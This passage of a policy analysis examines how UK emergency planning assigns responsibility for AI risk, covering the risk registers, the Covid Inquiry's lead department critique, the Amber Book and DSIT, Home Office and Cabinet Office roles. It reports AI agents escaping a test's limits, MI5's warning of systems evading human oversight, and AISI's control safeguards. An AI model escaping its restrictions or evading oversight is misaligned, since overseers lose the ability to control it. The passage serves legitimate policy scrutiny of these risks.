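Officials left out the scores because they thought probability estimates worked less well for risks that build up over years and spread through many systems. They used workshops and other methods for thinking about the future instead. The analysis also explains how an organisation can run its own workshop, combining several chronic risks and tracing their effects up to 20 years ahead. In its example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, companies try to hire more cyber specialists, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many companies exposed.

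Such a workshop could be useful, but nobody is required to hold one. The government said the analysis was meant to build understanding among businesses, academics, policymakers and people who work on risk. When an MP asked what the government was doing to raise awareness of AI risks, Clark (2025) cited the analysis among other measures in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for DSIT. An NSRA assessment also builds understanding, but a department has to prepare for the event it covers.

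AI can still influence emergency planning through other risks. The experts who review an acute risk can point out long-term trends that affect it. The UK Government said in a policy paper that it had worked with lead departments on cases where chronic risks such as AI could make acute ones worse. The guide to the 2026 register requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence of how chronic risks affect it. The Home Office might therefore consider how AI could help someone plan a chemical attack. But owners only have to consider AI's effect on emergencies already in the register, so an AI failure that matches none of its scenarios could still go unexamined.

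### The case for calling AI chronic

Ministers have mostly argued that AI changes risks the country already faces. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a Lords question about superintelligent AI and national security, Lloyd (2025) began by saying that AI's growing capabilities "may exacerbate existing" risks. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* takes a similar view. For example, the government's existing scenario for a cyber attack on health and social care would cover a criminal using AI to attack a hospital network.

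In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios for loss of control. Jarvis (2026) did not promise any in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written answer for the Cabinet Office. He said the government kept the register under review so that it contained the most suitable scenarios for emergency planning. He added that AI was listed among the chronic risks and that DSIT's own AI Risk Register did include loss of control. His answer suggests that the NSRA had no such scenario at the time, though he might not have disclosed a classified one.

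The NSRA's design supports the government's position to some extent. Officials choose a representative set of risks rather than every possible danger, which is enough for planning based on shared consequences. They give a risk more than one scenario when another version of it would have substantially different effects or require significantly different planning. An attack prepared with AI will often meet neither condition, so a separate AI scenario might leave two departments planning for the same attack.

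### The case for an acute scenario

In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience objected that AI was missing from the acute risks even though officials had accepted that its effects could be acute. It gave the examples of AI making accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation worse. These examples do not refute the government's argument, because they too show AI aggravating other problems. More tellingly, the think tank asked for the register to assign each risk to a department or team, especially risks that cut across departments, as AI does.

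The case for a separate scenario is stronger when the AI system itself causes the emergency, for example if a model used by many organisations suddenly fails or if humans lose control of a system. In the House of Lords on 26 January 2026, a peer quoted the head of MI5's warning about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control", and the AI Security Institute's warning that the worst case could be a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A department planning for a terrorist attack or a disease outbreak would have little reason to work out how to find such a system, stop it and deal with the company that built it.

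Officials already treat some dangers as both chronic risks and possible emergencies. The 2025 list of chronic risks includes changes in terrorism, changes in cyber security threats and animal disease, and the same edition has acute entries for bombings, cyber attacks on particular sectors and outbreaks of foot-and-mouth disease. Officials could therefore keep AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and also add an AI event to the NSRA, as long as the event met the rules for acute risks.

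### Testing AI against the registers' own rules

A risk can enter the register only if it is a distinct event that may need an emergency response and would substantially affect the UK's safety, security or critical systems. The sudden failure of a widely used model could meet both conditions if enough essential services depended on it. In his foreword to the 2025 edition, the Cabinet Office minister Pat McFadden cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a failure of ordinary software, as proof that a technical fault can disrupt essential services widely. But the outage is also a reason to plan for failures of shared software whether or not it uses AI. The 2025 edition had scenarios for technical failures at banks and in financial markets but none for a general digital failure. The government added one in 2026.

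Loss of control could be gradual, like the other chronic risks, if people handed over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. It could also be a sudden event, if a system escaped its restrictions and began to cause damage. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Such an escape would belong in the register only if officials could describe a plausible version that did serious harm across the country. It would probably meet the criterion of needing significantly different planning, because responders would have to contain the system as well as deal with the damage.

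A low probability would not exclude an AI risk from the register. The accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory and a major accident involving a large passenger ship both have full entries, although officials gave them the lowest likelihood score, a chance below 0.2% over five years.

Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty. The House of Lords Library notes high uncertainty about how likely loss of control is, what form it would take and when it might happen. Officials can use past accidents to estimate how often ships sink, but they have little experience of AI systems escaping control. The method allows them to give the estimate a low confidence rating, but to choose a worst-case scenario they must also judge which versions are too unlikely to include. Experts who disagree about what future systems will be able to do would probably disagree about that too.

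The assessment period makes this harder. Officials assess accidents over five years because they think they can do so with confidence, but malicious acts over only two because those threats change faster. Loss of control involves no attacker, so it would probably count as an accident and be assessed over five years. Yet AI changes at least as fast as many malicious threats. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* reports that computing power for training doubled every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow between 64 and 256 times in two years and at least 32,000 times in five. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for five years, but even much slower growth would mean assessing systems very different from today's.

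The NSRA excludes any danger that could arise only after five years. This may justify leaving some ideas about superintelligent AI to the separate work on chronic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought that work important because the register no longer covered chronic risks, and wanted it to look 15 to 25 years ahead and include extreme risks. But the five-year limit does not justify leaving out failures of AI systems already in use. Officials could write a scenario based on current models, assess it over two years and revise it as the technology changed. The rolling NSRA process would allow such frequent revisions, but officials would have to return to the two-year assessment period they formerly used for non-malicious risks.

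## The Covid-19 Inquiry's challenge and the larger role of the Cabinet Office, 2024 to 2025

A good scenario helps little if the department that owns it cannot get the rest of government to prepare. Officials had planned for an influenza pandemic under a lead department before 2020, but the country was still badly prepared for Covid-19. The Covid-19 public inquiry concluded that the lead department model was part of the reason and recommended that the government stop using it for the largest emergencies. Ministers kept the model but gave the Cabinet Office a bigger role in it.

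### Why a health ministry could not prepare the whole state

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), published on 18 July, covers how prepared the UK was when the pandemic began. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, found that the emergency planning structures of the UK and devolved governments had failed. Her ten recommendations concern "whole-system civil emergencies", which involve the public, businesses, charities and every level of government at once.

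The Department of Health and Social Care was the lead department for pandemics in England. It could ask the ministries in charge of schools, borders and wages for their plans but could not require them, because a Secretary of State has no authority over colleagues' departments. According to NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, the Inquiry found that the lead department model is "fundamentally unsuited" to preparing for whole-system emergencies because a single department has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government.

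Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister during the pandemic, had said much the same in evidence. He thought ministers had asked too much of the health department in early 2020 and should have recognised a whole-of-system crisis sooner (Markson, 2023, *'Significant overhaul is needed'*). The objection is mainly that the health department lacked authority over other departments. More epidemiologists would have improved its own plans but given it no power over the schools ministry.

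In her second recommendation, Hallett asks ministers to "abolish the lead government department model for whole-system civil emergency preparedness and resilience". She also asks them to have the Cabinet Office "lead on preparing for and building resilience to whole-system civil emergencies" across departments. This would include monitoring how well other departments had prepared, helping them correct problems and taking unresolved issues to a Cabinet-level committee and a group of senior officials.

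She did not propose ending the model for floods, animal disease or other emergencies that one department can largely manage. The recommendation is also about preparation. Most of the Inquiry's advice on running a response came in a second report, in November 2025. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, that report recommended that central taskforces coordinate the response to whole-system emergencies in each of the four nations.

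### The secret review of 2022

The Crisis Capabilities Review had already examined the model. Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, and Dominic Wilson, then a director general at the Ministry of Defence, completed it in February 2022 after consulting more than 60 civil servants. The government marked it "Official Sensitive", and it stayed secret until the Inquiry released it in December 2023.

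Rycroft and Wilson thought that the fuel protests, floods and foot-and-mouth outbreak of the early 2000s had shaped the central arrangements, and that crises had since become faster and more complicated. By Markson's account, they judged the lead department model a "mixed success" that worked for well-understood risks, such as flooding and some kinds of terrorist attack, but struggled with new kinds of crisis that did not fit neatly into one department. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up.

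Rycroft and Wilson's diagnosis is close to Hallett's, but their remedy goes in the opposite direction. They wanted to "reinvigorate" the lead department model. They said the Cabinet Office should get to know departments better, work out in advance what a crisis would demand of them, offer flexible support and stop pulling problems into the centre by reflex. The difference may come from their remits. Rycroft and Wilson studied how the centre responds to crises of every kind and found the load on it "unsustainable", while Hallett studied years of preparation for one catastrophe, during which the centre had done too little.

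They also found that the government had no formal process for choosing the official who would run a crisis response. That official's authority was often unclear, and friction slowed departments down in complicated crises. They proposed a trained group of senior officials from which the government could appoint a leader at the start of a crisis, and a permanent crisis team in the Cabinet Office to support that leader. They wanted ministers to use COBR less, normally for a single meeting at the start, with smaller groups managing the work after that. The government adopted several of these ideas in its new 2025 crisis manual, but not the advice about COBR.

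### The government keeps the model

In its reply to the Inquiry on 16 January 2025, the UK government (2025) agreed that the Cabinet Office needed a greater role in whole-system emergencies but said it would keep lead departments for them. Ministers made much the same argument from expertise as Lord Bassam had in 2004, and said that a single lead department gives a clear line of accountability.

Ministers also said they would concentrate on risks with a "catastrophic" impact level, the highest in the classified NSRA. The Cabinet Office therefore takes on its larger role in preparing for a risk only if the risk is in the NSRA with that score.

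People described this decision differently. The government said it "broadly agrees" with the recommendations overall. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* accurately reported that ministers had rejected the proposal to abolish the model. Hallett was more diplomatic, writing to the minister Pat McFadden on 19 March that the government had "not yet" fully accepted the recommendation. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), she also complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action". She acknowledged several improvements since the pandemic, including the new National Risk Register and a programme of exercises, but did not think they had fundamentally changed how central government prepared. She could not tell what the Cabinet Office's greater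 role would involve.

The UK Government gave a fuller answer in an update on 8 July 2025. It said that the Cabinet Office "now co-leads each whole-system risk" and described how:

- The Cabinet Office co-chairs a number of the boards that oversee catastrophic risks. These boards meet more often than before and examine individual sectors' plans in more depth.
- With the lead departments, it has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan gives indicative thresholds for a move to a response led by the Cabinet Office, and sets out who would then do what and which data they would need.
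- It has mapped the knock-on effects of these risks and the plans that exist for dealing with them, in order to find gaps.

Ministers again defended the lead departments. They argued that if the centre duplicated the departments' work, nobody would be sure whom to deal with or whose plan applied. They also promised to publish guidance on what lead departments must do, but published it late. The update marks the Inquiry's recommendation on simpler committees as closed, but not the one on the Cabinet Office.

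### The machinery at the centre

A board can take a problem it cannot solve to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers that can make decisions binding the whole government. The Prime Minister re-established the committee in July 2024 to oversee medium- and long-term preparation. The Health Secretary is a standing member, as the Inquiry had wanted. The Inquiry had also wanted the Prime Minister or a deputy to chair the committee, but the government gave the role to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Below the committee, the Head of Resilience chairs the Resilience Steering Board, a monthly meeting of directors from across government.

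The Cabinet Office also reversed an earlier change to its own structure. At the end of 2023 it said that separating crisis response from preparation had "created more stability and capacity for both tasks". In 2025 it merged the COBR Unit and the Resilience Directorate into a single COBR Directorate. The same directorate now helps to plan for a catastrophic risk and would run the central response to it, which should make the handover from planning to response easier. But Rycroft and Wilson had warned that officials with urgent work let preparation slip, and the separation had given some protection against that.

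The Resilience Action Plan, also dated 8 July 2025, sets out the government's wider programme. Its three objectives are to keep assessing how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare, and to strengthen the public bodies that deal with emergencies. Much of the plan is about households, charities, infrastructure companies and local responders. The most significant change for lead departments is that they must explain in their annual reports how they are managing their risks.

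The government's handbook on risk management describes three tiers of assurance: departments check themselves, the people who lead the system check the departments, and internal auditors check the result. In the plan, ministers also accepted that the arrangements for resilience covered the first two tiers and only began to cover the third. They intended to strengthen the third tier with red teaming, in which people outside the planning team look for weaknesses.

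### How the work divides in a national power cut

Ministers used the example of a national power cut to explain how shared leadership would work. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, as lead department, would concentrate on restoring power as fast as possible with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system. Every other department would deal with the effects in its own field, so the health department would look after hospitals and the education department schools.

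The Cabinet Office would coordinate these efforts. It would help departments share scarce resources, arrange meetings for ministers to make decisions, and send them regular reports covering every sector. It would also immediately use the Emergency Alerts system to tell people through their phones that a national power cut had probably happened and that they should listen to Radio 2 or Radio 4. Safety advice prepared with the BBC and the health department would follow on the radio.

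The example suits the government's argument because the cause of the emergency belongs clearly to one department. The energy department already works with the expert operator that directs engineers restarting power stations, and nobody would want the Cabinet Office to do that job. The Cabinet Office would coordinate only the consequences, which spread across government.

The cause and consequences of a pandemic are harder to separate than those of a power cut. Closing schools or borders may slow the disease as well as result from it, so the health department's advice on the cause quickly becomes an instruction to other ministries. The Inquiry's objection was strongest on this point, which the power cut does not test.

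### The Amber Book's three tiers

*The Amber Book* (UK government, 2025) sets out the rules for deciding who runs the response to a crisis. The Cabinet Office issued it on 28 April to replace its old manual. It applies to every type of crisis, whether sudden or slow to build, accidental or deliberate. The old manual had three levels of emergency, all involving central government, while the new one has three tiers of response, the first of which covers emergencies that local services handle themselves.

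| Tier | Signs that it is needed | Who runs the response |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Minor effects, mostly in one area and in few sectors | Local responders; the lead department and Cabinet Office watch events |
| Lead department | One sector badly hit or several affected; local services need help from central government | The lead department; the Cabinet Office monitors and helps if asked or needed |
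| COBR | National effects that spread between sectors or across borders; wide disruption to daily life; a rare event unlike those in existing plans; a task beyond the lead department's capacity or powers | The Cabinet Office coordinates; ministers decide together |

These are guides for officials' judgement, and no fixed number of deaths or homes without power activates COBR. Officials consider how severe the effects are, how complicated and unfamiliar the event is, and when and why it is happening. For example, a hostile state's interference in a general election could go straight to the top tier. Officials also consider how closely Parliament, the media and the public are watching. An emergency can therefore move up a tier partly because people have lost confidence in the response, even if the damage has not grown. It can move down when conditions improve.

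The internal plans for catastrophic risks are meant to be more specific than the Amber Book. They contain trigger points for each risk, which a general manual cannot provide.

### Who calls COBR and who chairs it

The Cabinet Office may learn of an emergency from the lead department, local responders, news reports or its own National Security Watchkeepers, who monitor events around the clock. Its officials quickly assess the harm, the number of sectors affected and whether the emergency is too big for the lead department's own structures. The lead department can ask for COBR, or the Cabinet Office can recommend it without being asked. The Prime Minister's office decides, on the advice of both. If there is doubt, the guidance favours opening COBR and closing it later if it proves unnecessary.

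Before ministers meet in COBR, officials normally meet to decide which questions need a minister. The Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's Secretary of State usually chairs the ministerial meeting. The chair must set aside departmental interests and act for the government as a whole. These meetings are Cabinet committees, so their decisions bind every minister, including those who argued against them. COBR therefore has the authority over departments that the health ministry lacked on its own, but only once a crisis is under way.

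The Amber Book includes an indicative timetable for a day of meetings. Departments send in their reports an hour after the secretariat's first discussion, and the secretariat issues a combined picture of the situation an hour later. Officials meet three hours after the start. Departments then update their reports, the secretariat issues a second picture, and ministers meet seven hours after the start. Departments, councils and devolved governments are supposed to fit their own work around this timetable.

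Two people lead the response from day to day. The Lead Minister, who is the Prime Minister or someone the Prime Minister chooses, usually chairs COBR and settles disputes between departments. The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner is an official who advises that minister and coordinates the work, and may come from the Cabinet Office or the lead department. The second post comes from the 2022 review. Rycroft and Wilson expected it usually to go to a director general, but the Amber Book sets the minimum at director, one grade lower. Lead departments should identify a suitable official for each of their risks in advance. If the choice is unclear when the crisis begins, the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, does the job until somebody else can take over.

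### What the lead department keeps, and when the Cabinet Office leads

The lead department keeps its role after COBR opens. It leads on the cause of the crisis, to stop matters getting worse, and on the main effect. It advises COBR on policy, and its plan should guide the response. Its press office leads on public messages, and the Cabinet Office adds strategy and staff if the crisis is large. No government has yet made emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but if they are needed, the lead department normally drafts them. The other departments handle the effects in their own sectors and report to COBR.

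In an ordinary COBR response, the Cabinet Office's task is therefore to coordinate. It does more in what the Amber Book calls a whole-of-system crisis, one whose catastrophic, spreading consequences demand a very large effort from government and society over a long period. The Cabinet Office then takes "a leadership role for the response". The manual does not give a separate list of duties for that role. One of its diagrams does distinguish a response coordinated from COBR from one directed from COBR, which suggests that in the worst crises the centre would give more orders and broker fewer agreements. (The Cabinet Office also steps in temporarily when it is unclear which department should lead.)

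COBR is meant for the urgent phase of a crisis. If a whole-system crisis continues, the Prime Minister sets up new committees, normally one for strategy and one for operations. From 2020 to 2022, Boris Johnson chaired the Covid-19 strategy committee and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster chaired the operations committee.

### Whether co-leadership answers the Inquiry

The new arrangements meet part of Hallett's objection. Before 2020, a health official who wanted a plan for closing schools had to rely on the education ministry's goodwill. Now the Cabinet Office can examine that ministry's plan at a risk board and, if it is poor, take the matter to a committee whose decisions bind both departments. Hallett asked for these powers, but not for a power to overrule a Secretary of State. She wanted the Cabinet Office to monitor departments, help them fix problems and escalate the rest, and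 the government says that it now does all three.

Hallett and the government disagree less about the Cabinet Office's tools than about who is responsible for using them. Hallett's recommendation would have the Cabinet Office lead the preparation, so it would be at fault if nobody had planned for school closures. In the government's version, the Cabinet Office shares the lead with a department that still owns the risk.

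It is unclear how much responsibility the Cabinet Office shares, because government documents describe its role differently. In the July update, it "co-leads" every whole-system risk. In the Amber Book, it "co-sponsors" the planning with the department that owns the risk and concentrates on how a response would work. In the Resilience Action Plan, published on the same day as the update, it "supports" the planning, which suggests a smaller role than co-leading. It also co-chairs only "a number of" the catastrophic risk boards, so some boards may have a different arrangement.

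The government's warning about duplication has some merit. An energy team in the Cabinet Office would know less than the energy department, and companies would not know which to contact. But Hallett's complaint was that nobody could oversee preparation across departments. The Cabinet Office could lead that work and still leave the engineers, doctors and industry contacts where they are. The government's account of the power cut describes a similar arrangement, but it mainly covers the response, with little about the years beforehand.

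Accountability is the weaker part of the compromise. The Amber Book makes the lead department answerable to Parliament, through its Secretary of State, for "the collective central government response", and makes the Lead Minister answerable for the same thing. This works if one person holds both posts. But according to the manual, the Prime Minister may act as Lead Minister in the most serious crises, which would leave two people answerable for one response. This overlap is most likely in the emergencies for which the government introduced co-leadership.

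Preparation has a similar problem. Suppose that, after the next pandemic, an MP asks why schools had no workable plan. The Education Secretary is responsible for schools, the Health Secretary owns the risk, and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster speaks for the Cabinet Office, which shares the lead. Each could truthfully point to the other two. The 2022 review found that departments were unwilling to take responsibility and that the Cabinet Office was unwilling to give it up, and a shared lead allows both to continue.

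Shared responsibility can work, because the two organisations can check each other. The thresholds in the operational plans should also help by setting in advance when the lead passes from one to the other. But those plans are internal, so MPs cannot see the thresholds, and nor can the companies and councils that would have to act.

An independent body could have made up for some of this. Hallett's tenth recommendation was for a permanent statutory body to advise governments, assess their preparedness and recommend improvements. Ministers replied in the Resilience Action Plan that they could not outsource responsibility for their plans, though Hallett's proposal did not require that, since the body would only have advised and assessed. They chose instead to have the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, convene several expert panels a year, each chaired by someone from outside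 government. The panels would read documents, interview officials and make recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the lead department. This is a real gain in scrutiny, but the Cabinet Office, which now shares responsibility for the plans, also instructs the Academy to convene the people who examine them.

### Whether an AI event counts as a whole-system risk

The government's usual examples of whole-system risks are pandemics and national power cuts. The Resilience Action Plan also announced a Home Defence Programme to prepare for a major conflict affecting the UK. None of these is an AI event. The plan does mention AI-enabled scientific tools among the technologies changing biological threats, and it reports that officials in Northumbria were exploring how AI might make communities more resilient.

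The government defines a whole-system risk as one with a catastrophic impact score in the NSRA. The public register of January 2025 did not list AI as an acute risk, so it gave AI no score. There was thus no public sign in 2025 that the Cabinet Office was co-leading preparation for an AI emergency, though a classified scenario may exist.

The Amber Book states that the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* "does not assign" a lead department to each of the chronic risks, which include AI, because these risks involve several departments. The analysis itself leaves this out. The Amber Book adds that chronic risks need a whole-of-government effort and that policy teams should reduce them through their ordinary work where appropriate. The Cabinet Office wrote this in April 2025, after it had shared the classified version of the analysis with departments but before it published the public version.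 The classified version is therefore less likely to have named an owner for AI, although a department could still hold the responsibility under another arrangement.

This reasoning is odd given the government's reply to the Inquiry. If an acute risk cuts across departments and could be catastrophic, the government assigns a lead department and adds the Cabinet Office, yet it treats the same breadth as a reason to give a chronic risk no lead department. Ministers might argue that a slow problem needs many policy changes rather than a lead department. That is reasonable for an ageing population or a skills shortage, but less convincing for AI, which officials described in the 2023 register as having both chronic and acute implications.

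If an AI emergency affected the whole country, the Amber Book would still apply, because it covers every type of crisis. An event unlike anything in existing plans is one of the signs that COBR is needed, and the Cabinet Office could take the lead within hours. But the Cabinet Office's role in planning, the risk boards, and the operational plans with their thresholds all depend on the risk being scored as catastrophic in the NSRA. Without that score, ministers would convene COBR with a general manual to guide them, and perhaps no department would have spent the previous years preparing for the event.

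## DSIT, the Home Office and the Cabinet Office: overlapping claims to AI risk, 2023 to mid-2026

The official registers class AI as a chronic risk and name no lead department for it, but three departments each did part of a lead department's work. DSIT made AI policy and tested advanced models. The Home Office dealt with the criminals and terrorists who might misuse them. The Cabinet Office kept the national risk assessment and ran COBR. This division of work applies only up to July 2026, when the reorganisation of Whitehall affected DSIT.

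### DSIT: policy, testing and a register of its own

The Prime Minister created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments. That autumn DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF), apparently the "central risk function" promised in the 2023 National Risk Register. CAIRF works with the AI Security Institute (AISI) to coordinate efforts to reduce the likelihood and harm of AI risks. The House of Lords Library includes loss of control among those risks.

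CAIRF keeps the AI Risk Register, which is separate from the National Risk Register. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks it contained. DSIT gave no number in its answer (reproduced by Parallel Parliament) but said it would start publishing the register from spring 2024. It said that CAIRF "owns" the register and runs the processes for identifying, assessing and preparing for AI risks. It described reducing the risks as a job for the whole of government, in which DSIT worked with "relevant risk owning departments", agencies and regulators.

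DSIT was therefore responsible for the list, while other departments owned at least some of the risks on it. The Cabinet Office has a similar role with the NSRA. The government has published a list of lead departments for most types of emergency, but DSIT's answer did not identify the "risk owning departments" for AI.

AISI, first called the AI Safety Institute, is the better-known part of DSIT's work. The government launched it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It tests models and develops ways to make them safer. Two of its teams work on loss of control. The control team designs safeguards to stop AI systems from undermining the people in charge of them. One such safeguard is to have an AI system flag suspicious behaviour for a human to check. The alignment team funds research into making systems follow human intentions.

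DSIT announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, told Parliament that the name better described what the staff had always worked on: serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of DSIT would deal with bias and discrimination. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and would set up a joint criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

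The AI Now Institute, an American research group, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later complained that the new name blurred the difference between safety and security. The institute nevertheless continued its work on loss of control. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and the control and alignment teams were still at work in 2025.

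AISI was not a regulator. The UK had no law specific to AI, and existing regulators applied general law to its use. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, but a year later it had not published a bill.

DSIT's place in national security was less clear on paper. The College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025) describes each department's part in protecting the country. Its entry on DSIT covers research security, disinformation, data, cyber resilience and technologies such as quantum computing, but mentions neither AI nor AISI. By contrast, according to its own entry, the environment department leads on "a significant number of risks" in the NSRA. The omission of AI is only weak evidence that DSIT did not consider itself the lead, because the guide is not a reliable inventory of what the department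 owned. The DSIT entry also leaves out telecommunications, which the 2023 list assigns to DSIT at every stage.

### The Home Office: the people who might misuse AI

The Home Office is the lead department for terrorism and serious organised crime, and leads on cyber crime policy. It oversees MI5, the National Crime Agency and Counter Terrorism Policing, coordinates the response to terrorist crises and is responsible for the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main law against hacking. These responsibilities apply whether or not AI is involved, so the Home Office and the police are already responsible for cases in which a fraudster clones a voice or a terrorist uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

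The joint team at AISI also gave the Home Office a share in AI research. Under Kyle's plan, the team would study crime and security issues that threaten British citizens. This is a sensible way to combine the two departments' knowledge, since Home Office staff know what criminals are trying to do and AISI's researchers can find out what a model will help them with. However, Kyle did not say which department would be answerable if the research uncovered an urgent danger.

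The Home Office also has a connection with loss of control through MI5. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in October 2025 that his service needed to "scope out the next frontier", meaning autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. He added that he was not forecasting film plots, and he expected MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about the problem already. MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, GCHQ to the Foreign Secretary and AISI, in that period, to the Technology Secretary. Studying a future threat is only the first of a lead department's duties, and it does not oblige anyone to write or rehearse a plan.

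### The Cabinet Office: the assessment and the crisis room

The Cabinet Office's claim comes from its position at the centre of government. Its National Security Secretariat supports the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, runs the COBR system and helps settle disagreements between departments. The secretariat also leads the National Cyber Strategy and coordinates the response to nationally significant cyber incidents, according to the College for National Security. It must also make sure the country is prepared for chemical, biological and radiological attacks.

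After the general election of July 2024, the government moved three technical units from the Cabinet Office to DSIT: the Government Digital Service, the Central Digital and Data Office, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services. In June 2025, it also moved responsibility for the government's own cyber security to DSIT. The Cabinet Office kept responsibility for the national cyber strategy.

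These moves put more of the government's knowledge of AI in DSIT and also made it a large user of the technology whose risks it was tracking. The Government Digital Service encourages departments to log the risks of their own AI systems and share the log with it and CAIRF (GDS). Because this is voluntary, what CAIRF knows about AI inside government depends partly on how many departments take part.

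### Who answers for national security risk in DSIT

In December 2025 an MP asked DSIT to name its Chief Risk Officer for national security risks. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied on 24 December but did not name anyone (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). He said that lead departments own the risks in the NSRA, and that DSIT manages those related to its work through its ordinary procedures. Staff report them to a senior team chaired by the permanent secretary, and an audit and risk committee then scrutinises them.

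The department had described these procedures more fully that July, in an account of its responsibilities (DSIT, 2025). Its directors general, the senior officials just below the permanent secretary, are "ultimately accountable" for risk management. An executive committee handles risks to the whole department and to its objectives.

That system mainly suits risks to the department's own work, such as a broadband programme running late or a grant scheme losing money. Preparing for a national risk requires a scenario, an estimate of the harm, and plans that hospitals, police forces and other ministries can use. One committee might oversee both, but an assurance that DSIT reports its risks internally does not show that anyone has done this preparation. Narayan also left it unclear whether DSIT had a Chief Risk Officer, which NSRA risks it owned, and whether any of them involved AI. He may have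 had security reasons for withholding details of the risks, but it would be harder to justify withholding the name or grade of a responsible official.

### A debate about MI5's warning

Peers debated McCallum's warning on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and Baroness Foster asked about its risk analysis and plan of action. Lord Leong replied for the government that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that companies were using the results to strengthen safeguards (Hansard, 2026). He said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress in AI, but did not say which department would take charge if a system escaped control.

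Clement-Jones said the government's response "appears fragmented". He objected to the absence of binding legislation, the renaming of AISI and the weakness of voluntary commitments. He did not allege that departments were disputing which of them should lead.

Leong had said that the government wanted regulators to control most AI at the point of use, so that existing law on data, equality or online safety would apply. Clement-Jones later asked whether this let the developers of general-purpose models escape regulation. Leong replied that AI had several layers, from infrastructure to models to applications, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. Responsibility for emergencies has the same gap. A health regulator can question a hospital about its software, and the health department can plan for the software to fail, but neither is obviously responsible for the company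 that trained the underlying model.

### Would loss of control enter the National Risk Register?

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, put the question about loss of control to the Cabinet Office in February 2026. Instead of answering yes or no, Jarvis pointed to the entry in DSIT's AI Risk Register, which he said covers "the full spectrum" of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

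This is the clearest public statement that someone in government had recorded the danger, but it did not answer the MP's question. The MP had asked about the NSRA, the register that departments use to prepare for emergencies. Jarvis, the minister in charge of it, instead described another department's AI Risk Register. An NSRA entry comes with an owner, a worst-case scenario and a review by outside experts, but Jarvis did not say whether an entry in the AI Risk Register comes with any of these.

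He also did not say who owned the entry. It may have been DSIT, which has the researchers, or one of the unnamed "risk owning departments", or several departments together. MPs could not work this out from the 2024 explanation, which covered little more than who kept the register.

### How departments coordinate

DSIT received three related questions on 20 February, the same day as the Cabinet Office, and Narayan answered all three on 5 March. The most direct was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations across government for loss of control. Narayan replied that many experts took the possibility seriously, and that AISI was studying both the abilities that could help a system evade control and the tendency of models to act against their instructions. AISI's Alignment Project would distribute up to £27 million for research, compared with the £15 million Leong had mentioned in January.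 Narayan added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

All of this is relevant to prevention, but none of it is a mechanism for coordination, such as a committee, a named official, a plan shared between departments or a rule for alerting the Cabinet Office. The government had some of these for emergencies in general, including COBR and the resilience committee of the National Security Council. It also had CAIRF, a DSIT team whose job was to coordinate work on AI risks. Narayan mentioned none of them. A short written answer is poor evidence that no arrangement existed, but it is surprising that a DSIT minister, asked about coordination, did not mention CAIRF.

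The government had already paid for advice on the subject. It commissioned Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, to examine what governments and companies should do. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, came out in July 2025. As the House of Lords Library summarises it, they recommended:

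- a shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it
- clear procedures in AI companies for escalating an incident, and government channels through which companies and whistleblowers could report one
- measures for containing a system that companies could apply quickly

These require a government official to agree the definition, receive the reports and decide when an incident at a company has become a national problem. Narayan did not mention the study or say who would do these jobs.

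The other two answers were less informative. When asked what assessment DSIT had made of AI risks across government, Narayan cited the National Security Strategy and AISI's research on cyber misuse, chemical and biological dangers and autonomous systems. When asked whether current methods for modelling the risks of frontier AI were adequate, he did not say, but described AISI's purpose, which includes making risk evaluation more rigorous. His answer shows that DSIT thought the science needed improvement, but an emergency planner would also have wanted to know how far to trust the current methods.

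### The letter to business of April 2026

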